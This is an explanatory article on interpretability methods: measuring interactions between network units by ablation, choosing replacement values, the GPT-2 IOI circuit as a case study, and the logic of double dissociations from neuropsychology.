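# Methods for identifying which units of a neural network interact and how

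## What it means for two units to interact

Two parts of a neural network, biological or artificial, *interact* when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. One of the oldest ways to learn what a part does is to remove it and see what changes. Researchers apply this method to brains already damaged by disease or surgery, and to language models, where a few lines of code can switch a component off and on again. The results are easy to interpret when each part contributes separately, but much harder when parts interact.

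If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. If one part acts only by feeding the other, removing either does the full damage, and the experimenter will count one mechanism twice. In a post on how to attribute a model's behaviour to its parts, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris argue that anyone who does not measure interactions has assumed they are zero. They give the example of a program that decides whether a sentence is in French. Replacing one word with an English one doesn't change the program's answer, but replacing all of them does.

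### Units, scores and losses

A *unit* is any part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on separately. It may be a neuron, a layer, a region of a brain, a learned feature (a pattern of activity that represents something recognisable), or an attention head (a component of a language model that moves information from one position in a text to another). The choice of unit limits what an experiment can find. For example, removing whole layers cannot reveal even a strong interaction between two neurons in the same layer.

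The *output score* Y is the single number an experiment uses to measure the network's behaviour. For language models, Y is often the difference between two logits, the raw scores a model gives candidate next words before converting them into probabilities. If the right word is "Mary" and a plausible wrong one is "John", Y is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

*Ablation* means replacing a unit's activation with a value that does not carry the unit's information about the current input. Zero is the simplest replacement, though not always the best one. The *loss* from ablating a set of units S is

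L(S) = (Y intact) − (Y with S ablated)

and it is negative if the network does better without S. The *interaction* between units A and B is the part of the joint loss that the two single losses leave unexplained:

I(A,B) = L(A and B together) − L(A) − L(B)

A positive I means that joint removal costs more than the sum of the single removals, and a negative I that it costs less. Computing it takes four measurements: the network intact, without A, without B, and without both. Written in terms of those four scores,

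I(A,B) = (Y without A) + (Y without B) − (Y intact) − (Y without both)

The same terms also group in a more telling way:

I(A,B) = [(Y without A) − (Y without both)] − [(Y intact) − (Y without B)]

The left bracket is how much worse a network without A performs when B is also removed. The right bracket is how much worse the intact network performs when B is removed. So I is the change in B's importance when A is removed. The formula treats A and B alike, so I is also the change in A's importance when B is removed, and an experimenter can't use it to determine which of the two acts on the other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines a "cross-interaction" between components of a language model that, for a pair, equals I.

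Most pairs of units probably do not interact much. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) applied the same formula to groups of 12 neurons in three small language models, choosing neurons that had a large effect on the answers to two-step questions. In one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, only 4 of 726 pairs departed from additivity by more than his threshold, the larger of 5% of the whole group's effect and three times the measurement noise.

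The value of I also depends on the score. For example, two units might each add 1 to the logit difference between two names, so that Y is 2 with both intact, 1 with either removed and 0 with both removed. I is then exactly zero. If Y is instead the probability of the right name in a choice between the two, the same network gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Removing either unit alone lowers Y by 0.15, removing both lowers it by 0.38, and I is about +0.08. The two independent units look slightly redundant only because the curve that turns logits into probabilities is flatter near the top.

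### Six toy circuits

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) suggested that researchers first test methods on toy models with the awkward kinds of dependence built in. Six circuits of two units each are enough for this. Each circuit has one input, x = 1, and ablation sets a unit to 0.

| Circuit | Units | Output | Y intact | L(A) | L(B) | L(AB) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
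| Additive | A = x, B = x | Y = A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | A = x, B = x | Y = AB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chain | A = x, B = A | Y = B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | A = x, B = x | Y = max(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Dormant backup | A = x, B = x(1 − A) | Y = A + B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Suppression | A = 2x, B = x | Y = max(0, A − B) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

In the AND circuit, the output needs both units, so removing one does as much harm as removing both. The chain gives the same numbers, but here the reason is that A affects the output only through B, so removing either unit breaks the path and removing both does no more harm.

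The OR circuit is plain redundancy, since both units are active and either one suffices. In the dormant backup, B is inactive in the intact network because A = 1 makes x(1 − A) zero. When A is ablated, B becomes active, so the output stays at 1 and the loss is 0. Ablating B alone also causes no loss, because B was contributing nothing.

In suppression, B subtracts from what A delivers, so removing B raises the score from 1 to 2, a loss of −1. Removing A, or both A and B, lowers the score to 0, a loss of 1. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − (−1) = +1, the same as for the two redundant circuits, even though A and B are not redundant. It is positive here because removing B raises the score only when A is present. A positive I by itself is therefore poor evidence of redundancy, and experimenters should always check the single losses as well.

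The whole row of four measurements is still not enough to identify the mechanism, because AND and chain have identical values, and so do OR and dormant backup. The same ambiguity arises in real experiments. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports pairwise interactions among three neurons of a walking circuit, in a simulation built on a nervous system's wiring diagram. The strongest pair had a negative interaction, which fits a serial pathway but does not establish one. The paper leaves the mechanism open because it has no independent evidence about how the two cells connect.

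Philosophers of causation described the OR and backup cases long before researchers began ablating attention heads. Mueller explains both with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike at once, either one alone would have broken it. This is *overdetermination*, which corresponds to the OR circuit. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it had she missed. This is *preemption*, which corresponds to the dormant backup. By 2024 researchers had documented preemption in language models but had not shown a clear instance of simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller argues that when several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

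### Connection, influence and non-additivity

"A and B interact" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from switching between them. It can mean that a *connection* exists, a path along which a signal could pass from A to B. It can mean *influence*, where changing A's activity changes B's. Or it can mean *non-additivity*, where I is not zero. Any one of these can hold without the other two.

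For connection alone, let A = x, let B = max(0, A − 5), and let Y = A + B. There is a wire from A to B, but at x = 1 the signal never reaches B's threshold. B stays at 0 whether A is present or not, the losses are 1, 0 and 1, and I is zero. Real nervous systems contain many such wires. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons one at a time with light in the head of a millimetre-long worm whose wiring biologists have mapped in detail, and recorded how the other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs across 113 animals. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, met their strict criterion for influence, and a large fraction of the pairs with a direct wired connection fell into the group that they classed as having none. (The worms were immobilised, so a wire that was silent in this experiment may not be silent in a crawling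 animal.)

In the atlas, some neurons also responded to others with which they share no synapse, partly because neurons release signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to their targets. Artificial networks have no such fluid, but one unit can still influence another through a third. Let A = x, C = A, B = C and Y = A. A and B are not directly connected, but ablating A changes B from 1 to 0. Y does not depend on B, so L(B) = 0 and the effects of A and B on Y add exactly.

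The AND and OR circuits show only non-additivity. Both units take their value from x and neither has a path to the other, so ablating one does not change the other's activity. They interact only because the output combines them non-additively. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) define two variables as interacting in a function f if f cannot be written as the sum of one function that ignores the first variable and another that ignores the second. They prove that inputs to a feedforward network can interact only if their paths meet at a common hidden unit, where a nonlinear activation function combines them. If the paths stay separate until the final weighted sum, their contributions add. The theorem is about input features, but the argument also applies to any units treated as inputs to the part of the network downstream of them.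 Such units can interact without being connected to each other, as long as they share a descendant.

MacLeod and colleagues note that a completely linear function has no interactions, a rule that holds when the inputs vary independently of each other. Every line of the chain is linear, yet its I is −1 because A and B do not vary independently. Once an experimenter sets B to 0, whatever A sent to B is lost. A negative I can therefore come from the way the output combines two units, as in AND, or from one unit lying on the other's only route to the output, as in the chain.

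The two sources of non-additivity can also cancel. Let A = x, B = (x + A)/2 and Y = min(1.5, A + B). When x = 1, A and B are both 1 and the cap holds Y at 1.5. Setting A to 0 lowers B to 0.5 and Y to 0.5. Setting only B to 0 lowers Y to 1, and setting both to 0 lowers Y to 0. The losses are therefore 1, 0.5 and 1.5, so I is zero. The cap alone would give I = +0.5, but A's influence on B contributes −0.5. Zero interaction at one input, with one replacement value, is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it looks.

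Influence also does not always pass along a chain of causes. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but nobody would say that he survived because of the boulder. The dormant backup has the same structure, with ablating A as the boulder, B switching on as the ducking, and the unchanged output as the survival. A strongly influences B, and with A ablated the output depends entirely on B, yet ablating A does not change the output.

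Neuroscientists have standard names for some of these distinctions, but the names are easy to misread. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define *functional connectivity* as statistical dependence between two neural systems and *effective connectivity* as the influence of one on the other. Statistical dependence is weaker than any of the three claims above. In the additive circuit, A and B are perfectly correlated as x varies because both copy x, but neither affects the other. According to *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models*, anatomical connection constrains effective connectivity without determining it. Randi and colleagues call their 1,310 pairs "functionally connected", but they stimulated one neuron and observed another, and they note that these are effective connections, summed over every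 path between the two cells.

### A real circuit: indirect object identification

The toy circuits have the advantage that their mechanism is known in advance. The nearest thing to that in a real language model is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task is *indirect object identification*, or IOI. The model reads a prompt such as

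> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

and should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, output the one that is left. The output score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, with varying names, places and objects, it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

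GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them) and copies information from those with high weight. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of the 144 heads, which they divided into seven groups. In their notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both counted from zero.

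| Group | Heads | What the group does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use the previous-token record to attend to the word after the first "John", and produce the same signal |
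| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little normally, but take over the name-movers' job when those are gone |
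| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last word, attend to a name and lower its logit |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John. These heads suppress attention to John, the wrong name, so removing them lowers the score, despite what "inhibition" may suggest. Removing the negative name-movers raises the score. Wang and colleagues speculated that a model might learn such heads because they keep it from being too confident when it is wrong.

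The groups match the toy circuits only loosely. The heads that detect the repeated name feed the S-inhibition heads, which act through the name-movers, so together they look like a chain. The backup heads look like dormant backups, and Wang and colleagues discovered them after being surprised that the model could still do the task without the name-movers. But only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name-movers in what they attend to and copy, and when Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interactions, they found that some of the backups do not depend on the name-movers at all.

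We learn very little from knowing that two heads are connected in this model, because all heads read from and write to a shared running sum, the *residual stream*. Any head therefore has a direct path to every head in a later layer. Of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads, 9,504 lie in different layers and are connected in this sense. The heads in each of the other 792 pairs share a layer and cannot influence each other, though their combined effect on the output can still differ from the sum of their separate effects. The connections alone are therefore not enough to identify seven groups of heads.

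GPT-2 small is old, and Wang and colleagues already described it in 2022 as orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. Researchers still use it because its parts are so well documented. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the IOI circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the IOI task partly so that the results could be compared with the existing account, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the documented name-movers and backups to test a method for finding backups.

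That account is still missing parts of the mechanism, however. With every head outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's score. But a deliberate search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the whole model differently found differences as large as 3.09 on a score of 3.56. The circuit also covers only attention heads. Between its attention layers, the model has layers called MLPs, which process each position separately, and Wang and colleagues examined these only briefly. When they ablated any single MLP other than the first, the model could still do the task. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first, it lost the ability completely.

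## Removing one unit, and what to put in its place

In the simplest ablation experiment, the experimenter picks one unit, a set of inputs and an output score Y. The experimenter runs the intact network on each input and records Y, then runs the network on the same input again, overwriting the chosen unit's activation with a replacement value. Every later unit computes as usual from whatever it now receives. L(A) is then the average loss over all the inputs.

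A positive L(A) shows that unit A matters for this score, on these inputs, with the rest of the network intact. The result can change if any of these three conditions changes. For example, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed one block at a time from MambaVision, an image classifier. Removing one of the late blocks lowered the classifier's accuracy but raised the average probability it gave to the right class, so whether that block helps depends on the score used.

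A loss of zero is even less informative. In the toy OR circuit, L(A) is 0 even though A alone could produce the output if B were missing. A unit with no path to the output would also give a loss of 0, so distinguishing it from A requires a second removal.

### Four replacement values

An experimenter can't simply delete an activation, because the later layers need a number to compute with. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) has no null value for a component's output. Researchers commonly use one of four replacements.

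*Zero ablation* writes 0. To see what it removes, it helps to split the unit's activation into its average μ and a deviation δ(x) that depends on the input, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both terms, including the constant one, which carries no information about the input. It adds false information whenever 0 is not neutral for the later layers, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect 0 to be neutral.

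*Mean ablation* replaces a unit's activation with its mean μ over a reference set of inputs, which removes only δ(x). Information that the reference inputs share remains. If they are all IOI prompts, the mean still encodes that the sentence contains two names and that a name comes next. The mean can also be a value that the unit never takes, such as 5 for a unit that is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half.

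*Resample ablation* replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random. The unit does produce this value, but the value carries information about the wrong input. A head that signalled a repeated "John" may now signal a repeated "Tom", in a sentence with no Tom in it. Resampling also moves the activation further than mean ablation does. If the activation has variance σ², its mean squared distance is σ² from the mean μ and 2σ² from an independent draw, so the root-mean-square distance is √2 times as large under resampling. As this predicts, Kousar and Zia found that resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of MambaVision's 12 blocks, and significantly less in none.

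*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces *optimal ablation*, which replaces the unit's value with the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss over the inputs. Because a* is constant, it carries no information about the current input, and it disrupts the later layers as little as any constant can. There is no formula for a*, so it has to be found by search. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out inputs no longer improves. The result may not be a value the unit would normally take. It also depends on the task, and if every input had the same right answer, the best constant might supply that answer.

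### A unit that is normally far from zero

Suppose a network has to classify its input x as +1 or −1, and the two are equally common. Unit A outputs 10 + x, and unit B outputs 2x. A later unit computes D = (A − 10) + B, and the network outputs "plus" if D is positive and "minus" if D is negative.

| Value written into A | D when x = +1 | D when x = −1 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | +3 | −3 | 100% |
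| Mean (10) | +2 | −2 | 100% |
| Resampled (9 or 11) | +1 or +3 | −3 or −1 | 100% |
| Zero | −8 | −12 | 50% |

If Y is the share of right answers, mean ablation gives a loss of 0 and zero ablation a loss of 50 percentage points. Both remove what A knew about x, which B can supply anyway. But for the later unit, A = 0 does not mean "no evidence". It means evidence of strength 10 for "minus", on every input. Any constant between 8 and 12 would have done no harm. (Averaging can hide the problem completely. If Y is the margin in favour of the right answer, zero ablation gives −8 on one input and +12 on the other. The average is 2, the same as for mean ablation, so the two methods agree on a loss of 1.)

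Real language models contain extreme versions of unit A. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations in LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than the median and nearly the same on every input. The largest averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141. When the researchers set these activations to zero at a single layer, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity. When they set the same activations to their means instead, accuracy was 68.94% and perplexity was unchanged. Both results are correct, because the activations work as constants. The rest of the model needs them, as the zero ablation shows, even though they carry almost no information about the text, as the mean ablation shows.

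Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models and found that the effect varied between models. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 7.26 to 18,440.82 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. They found no clear way to predict which models would collapse.

For ordinary units, zero ablation and mean ablation often agree. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter for arithmetic lowered the score on a set of school maths problems by 40.6 with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Agreement seems to depend on how close the units' average values are to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the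 same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method across grammatical tasks. In five models whose units average close to zero, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, which contains the IOI circuit and whose units often have averages well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the unit carried about the current input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value itself. That value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may be so inconsistent with the other units' values that later activations take values they never took in training. Only deletion reflects the unit's contribution, but an ablation experiment measures their combined effect.

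The argument for the optimal constant, a*, follows from this. If a replacement value is chosen without regard to the current input, whether fixed or random, its expected loss is an average of the losses that individual constants would give. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, which is the loss at a*, so optimal ablation gives the lowest loss of any such method. Like the others, it deletes all the information the unit carried about the input. If zero ablation gives a higher loss than a*, the excess must therefore come from spoofing rather than deletion.

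They measured the excess on the IOI task for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, defining loss as the change from the intact model's predictions. For comparison, they also replaced each activation with the one from a *matched input*, which is the same prompt with different names (a form of the swapping experiments that a later section covers).

| Replacement | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss, median unit | Rank correlation with matched-input losses |
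|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median unit, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the loss under zero ablation and two-thirds of the loss under mean ablation. The rank correlations show that the choice of replacement also changes which units look important, which would not happen if spoofing made up the same proportion of every unit's loss.

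Even the loss at a* does not measure deletion alone, because any value the unit could take may slightly distort the later layers' computation, as Li and Janson acknowledge. An experimenter might also want to know something other than how well the model could do without the unit's information. For example, an engineer who plans to delete a head to save computation needs to know what happens when its output is zero. *Thinking Sparks!* deliberately uses zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, and does not treat the result as an estimate of the heads' normal effect.

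The choice of replacement matters more when the experimenter replaces most of the network to test whether a small circuit is enough by itself. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated such a test on the IOI circuit using resampled values instead of means, the circuit reproduced less of the model's behaviour. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the three older methods gave results within seven points of each other when used to remove the important components. When they were used to replace everything else instead, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better partly because they also erased components that had made the prediction less likely.

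### Activations the network never produces

A replacement value can be normal for the unit and still put the network in an abnormal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the joint activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius r, and are (r, 0) on one input and (0, r) on another. Copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second changes the pair to (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each value occurs naturally on its own. Resample ablation of a single unit combines values from different inputs in the same way.

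Grant and colleagues then tested three common ways of altering a model's activations. In each, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. This does no harm if the later weights multiply the unusual part by zero, since it then can't affect the output. It is harmful when an unusual activation switches on a route that no natural input uses.

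A small network built to show this has three hidden units and answers "class A" if any of them is positive and "class B" otherwise. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation flips the answer to A, as expected. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the flip comes entirely from the third hidden unit, which is inactive on every natural input of either class. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would take the flip as confirmation of how the network normally separates the classes. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activation gives class A in some contexts and class C in others, including contexts where natural activations would not give C.

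As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural activations when they train the procedure that alters them. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They say that it only lowers the risk, and that they have no general test for which departures from natural activations are harmful.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put a number on how far each replacement goes. They pair every prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement and its false counterpart. If m is the midpoint of the unit's two activations, Δ the partner's activation minus the prompt's own, and v the value the experimenter writes in, the dose is

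λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's signal as it was, 0 removes it, and −1 turns it into the partner's. In the plus-or-minus network above, when x = +1, the unit's own activation is 11 and its partner's is 9, so m = 10 and Δ = −2. Writing in 0 then gives a dose of −10, which reverses the signal and makes it ten times stronger instead of removing it. When x = −1, writing in 0 gives a dose of +10, which makes the signal ten times stronger without reversing it. Ahmad and colleagues studied the neurons that carry most of the true-or-false judgement in four language models. They found that zero and mean ablation gave a different dose on every prompt, sometimes far outside the natural range. Mean ablation was neutral on average, but a prompt that differed little from its partner still got a large dose. They tested only one task, though the formula applies wherever such pairs exist.

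An experimenter can also measure how much damage any disturbance of the same size would do. Kousar and Zia took the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output and shuffled it across the output's channels, which keeps its size and location but destroys its relation to what the block computed. Removing MambaVision's most important-looking block cost 1.13 percentage points of accuracy, and the shuffled change cost 1.29. The block sits where the network is fragile, and its single loss says little about what it computes. The same test on DeiT-Small, another image classifier, gave a different answer. Five of its 12 layers lost significantly more from the real ablation than from the shuffled one, by up to 4.2 points. (The contrast is less stark than it looks. Removing one MambaVision block costs only 0.34 points on average, which leaves little room for a large difference.)

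Some researchers check directly that their interventions keep activations within the normal range. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, against a natural range of 0.90 to 1.11, and pointed in nearly the same direction. This check rules out gross disruption, but it would miss a case like Grant and colleagues' silent unit, which a small change in the wrong direction can switch on.

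### What a single removal assumes

Inferring function from removing one unit assumes that the unit is a meaningful part of the network. Sometimes it is, as in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Ahmad and colleagues found one neuron that accounts for 52.7% of the model's margin between "true" and "false". But if a network stored the same judgement as the average of 100 neurons, removing any one of them would change it by about 1%, and a search that removed neurons one at a time would find nothing.

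The experimenter also assumes that the removal does not disturb the rest of the network for unrelated reasons. The choice of reference set can break this assumption. When Kousar and Zia gave MambaVision larger images, real ablation did 0.23 points more damage than shuffled ablation if they recomputed the means on images of the new size. With means from the smaller images, the difference disappeared because the outdated means disturbed the network enough to hide it.

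Finally, the inputs have to exercise the unit's function. Removing the IOI name-movers would not hurt performance on sentences without names. Less obviously, a test can also fail when the inputs do call for the function but are too familiar. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that ablating attention by making it uniform lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of input by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across models, the two effects correlated at just 0.24, so an experimenter who tested only familiar inputs could not have predicted which models would change their behaviour on new ones.

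## Comparing the effects of damage across tasks

If removing a unit lowers a network's score on a task, the unit may contribute specifically to that task, or its removal may disrupt the whole network. Testing the network on a second task helps to distinguish these cases, because general disruption should lower both scores. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have long reasoned this way. In 1825 the French physician Bouillaud proposed that two activities are separate if damage can disrupt each without disrupting the other.

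Let L₁(A) be the performance lost on task 1 from damaging part A, and L₂(A) the performance lost on task 2. In a *single dissociation*, damage to A harms task 1 and spares task 2, so L₁(A) is large and L₂(A) is near zero. For example, people with damage confined to the brain's language areas lose much of their language but can largely still do arithmetic (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, *The LLM Language Network*, 2025). A *double dissociation* adds damage to a second part, B, usually in another patient, that harms task 2 and spares task 1.

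The spared task is often impaired too, but less than the other. In deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, patients may read "forest" as "tree", and they usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. But one patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words correctly and did worse on concrete ones. Neuropsychologists count the contrast between CAV and the typical patients as a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words.

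### From a double dissociation to separate systems

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice examined the inference from this pattern to separate mental systems at length in 1988. It needs roughly these premises:

1. The mind consists of discrete components, each with its own function.
2. Damage can disable one component and leave the others intact.
3. The intact components go on working as they did before.
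4. The patients had the same components before their injuries, so results from different people can be combined.
5. The difference between the two scores reflects a lost function, and not just the difficulty of the tasks or chance.

*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the first two as the traditional view of what brain damage can reveal. If all five hold, lesion A removed something that task 1 needs and task 2 does not, and lesion B did the reverse.

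Two tasks can show a double dissociation even when they have nearly everything in common. Suppose task 1 uses components 1 to 9 of a ten-component system, and task 2 uses components 2 to 10. Damage to component 1 harms only task 1 and damage to component 10 harms only task 2, which is a perfect double dissociation between tasks that share eight components. Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation isn't reliable as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits.

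The inference is also an argument that A and B do not share a function, made without ever damaging both. This leaves a gap. Suppose A normally does task 1 and B normally does task 2, but each can do 40% of the other's work if the other is missing:

| | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on task 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Score on task 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

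The single lesions give a clean double dissociation, but the interaction I(A,B) is 1 − 0.6 − 0 = +0.4 on each task because each part partly backs up the other. Detecting this interaction requires damaging both parts together.

### One resource or two

A single dissociation, in which damage abolishes one task and spares another, can occur even when both tasks depend on the same system, because one task may be harder than the other. Suppose two tasks draw on one shared resource, such as attention, and that task 1 needs 80 units of it and task 2 needs 40. Damage that leaves 60 units will abolish task 1 and spare task 2.

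The same account can't easily explain the reverse pattern in a second patient, because anyone with enough of the resource for task 1 also has enough for task 2. More generally, suppose both scores depend only on how much of the resource is left, and having more never makes either score worse. If one patient beats another on task 1, the first must have more of the resource, so they can't do worse on task 2. A double dissociation breaks this rule, which is why neuropsychologists value it above a single dissociation.

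A double dissociation doesn't quite prove that two quantities are involved. A network might have one setting for how readily it responds, and miss faint signals if the setting is too low or respond to noise if it is too high. One lesion lowers the setting, so the network scores 30 at detecting signals and 100 at ignoring noise. Another lesion raises it, so the network scores 100 at detecting signals and 30 at ignoring noise. The two lesions doubly dissociate the tasks by moving the same setting in opposite directions.

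What does follow logically? Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, returned to a question for which they had set out a framework in 1988. As Kadlec and van Rooij explain, that framework identifies a stronger pattern, the *reversed association*, which is enough to infer at least two processes. In a reversed association, the two scores rise together across some patients and move in opposite directions across others. Adding a patient who scores 20 on both tasks to the example above would produce one:

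| Patient | Detecting signals | Ignoring noise |
|---|---|---|
| New patient | 20 | 20 |
| Setting too low | 30 | 100 |
| Setting too high | 100 | 30 |

Down the table, the first score rises throughout, while the second rises and then falls. This could not happen if both scores depended only on the same quantity and each score either never fell or never rose as that quantity increased, so something else must vary between the patients. The extra "process" could simply be the overall severity of the damage, and it need not have its own place in the brain or serve only one task.

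### Whether the damage stays local

The *locality assumption* is the premise that intact components work as they did before the damage. Farah (1994) argued against it in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. If the parts of a brain continually influence each other, damage to one will change what the others do, so the patient's behaviour will not be normal behaviour with one function missing.

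A task can seem unaffected by damage because other parts of the network have taken it over, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit. Damaging a part can also mislead by harming tasks that barely use that part's information, as zeroing the massive activations did in LLaMA2-7B.

Farah's article drew objections about what follows from dropping the locality assumption. In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) questioned how her computational models violated it. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) accepts the criticism of locality but denies that it requires distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern spread over many units. A network can store each word in its own unit even if its units strongly influence each other, as they do in the dormant backup circuit.

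Recovery makes the effects of damage even harder to interpret, because clinicians often test patients months or years after the injury. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and then retrained it, trying to reproduce surface dyslexia, in which patients have particular trouble with words that are both rare and irregularly spelled. The network showed only a small effect of this kind immediately after the damage, but a strong dissociation after retraining. Someone who tested only the retrained network might attribute the dissociation to the damage, when relearning produced most of it.

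### A double dissociation without separate modules

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) posed the best-known challenge to the premise of discrete components by damaging a reading network in different places. The network is *connectionist*, meaning that it learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. It converts a word's letters into semantic features, which stand for aspects of the word's meaning, and then converts those features into sounds. A feedback loop between the semantic units and a group of "clean-up" units pulls a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one.

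The network uses the same components for concrete and abstract words, which differ only in that concrete words have more semantic features. The clean-up loop therefore supports concrete words more, while abstract words depend more on the pathway from the letters. Damage to the connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, as in typical deep dyslexia, while severe damage to the clean-up loop mainly impaired concrete words, as in CAV.

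Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network reads a word correctly if the word gets total support of at least 5. A concrete word and an abstract word each use both routes, but to different degrees. The concrete word gets 4 from the letter pathway and 6 from the loop, and the abstract word gets 7 from the letter pathway and 1 from the loop. Halving the letter pathway's support leaves the concrete word with 8 and the abstract word with 4.5, so only the abstract word fails. Removing the loop leaves the concrete word with 4 and the abstract word with 7, so only the concrete word fails.

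The location of the damage also didn't determine which deficit appeared. Lesions of equal size in the same pathway destroyed different random sets of connections, and damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. This is a serious problem for the traditional method, which needs only one patient of each type, because two patients with opposite deficits could have the same amount of damage to the same pathway.

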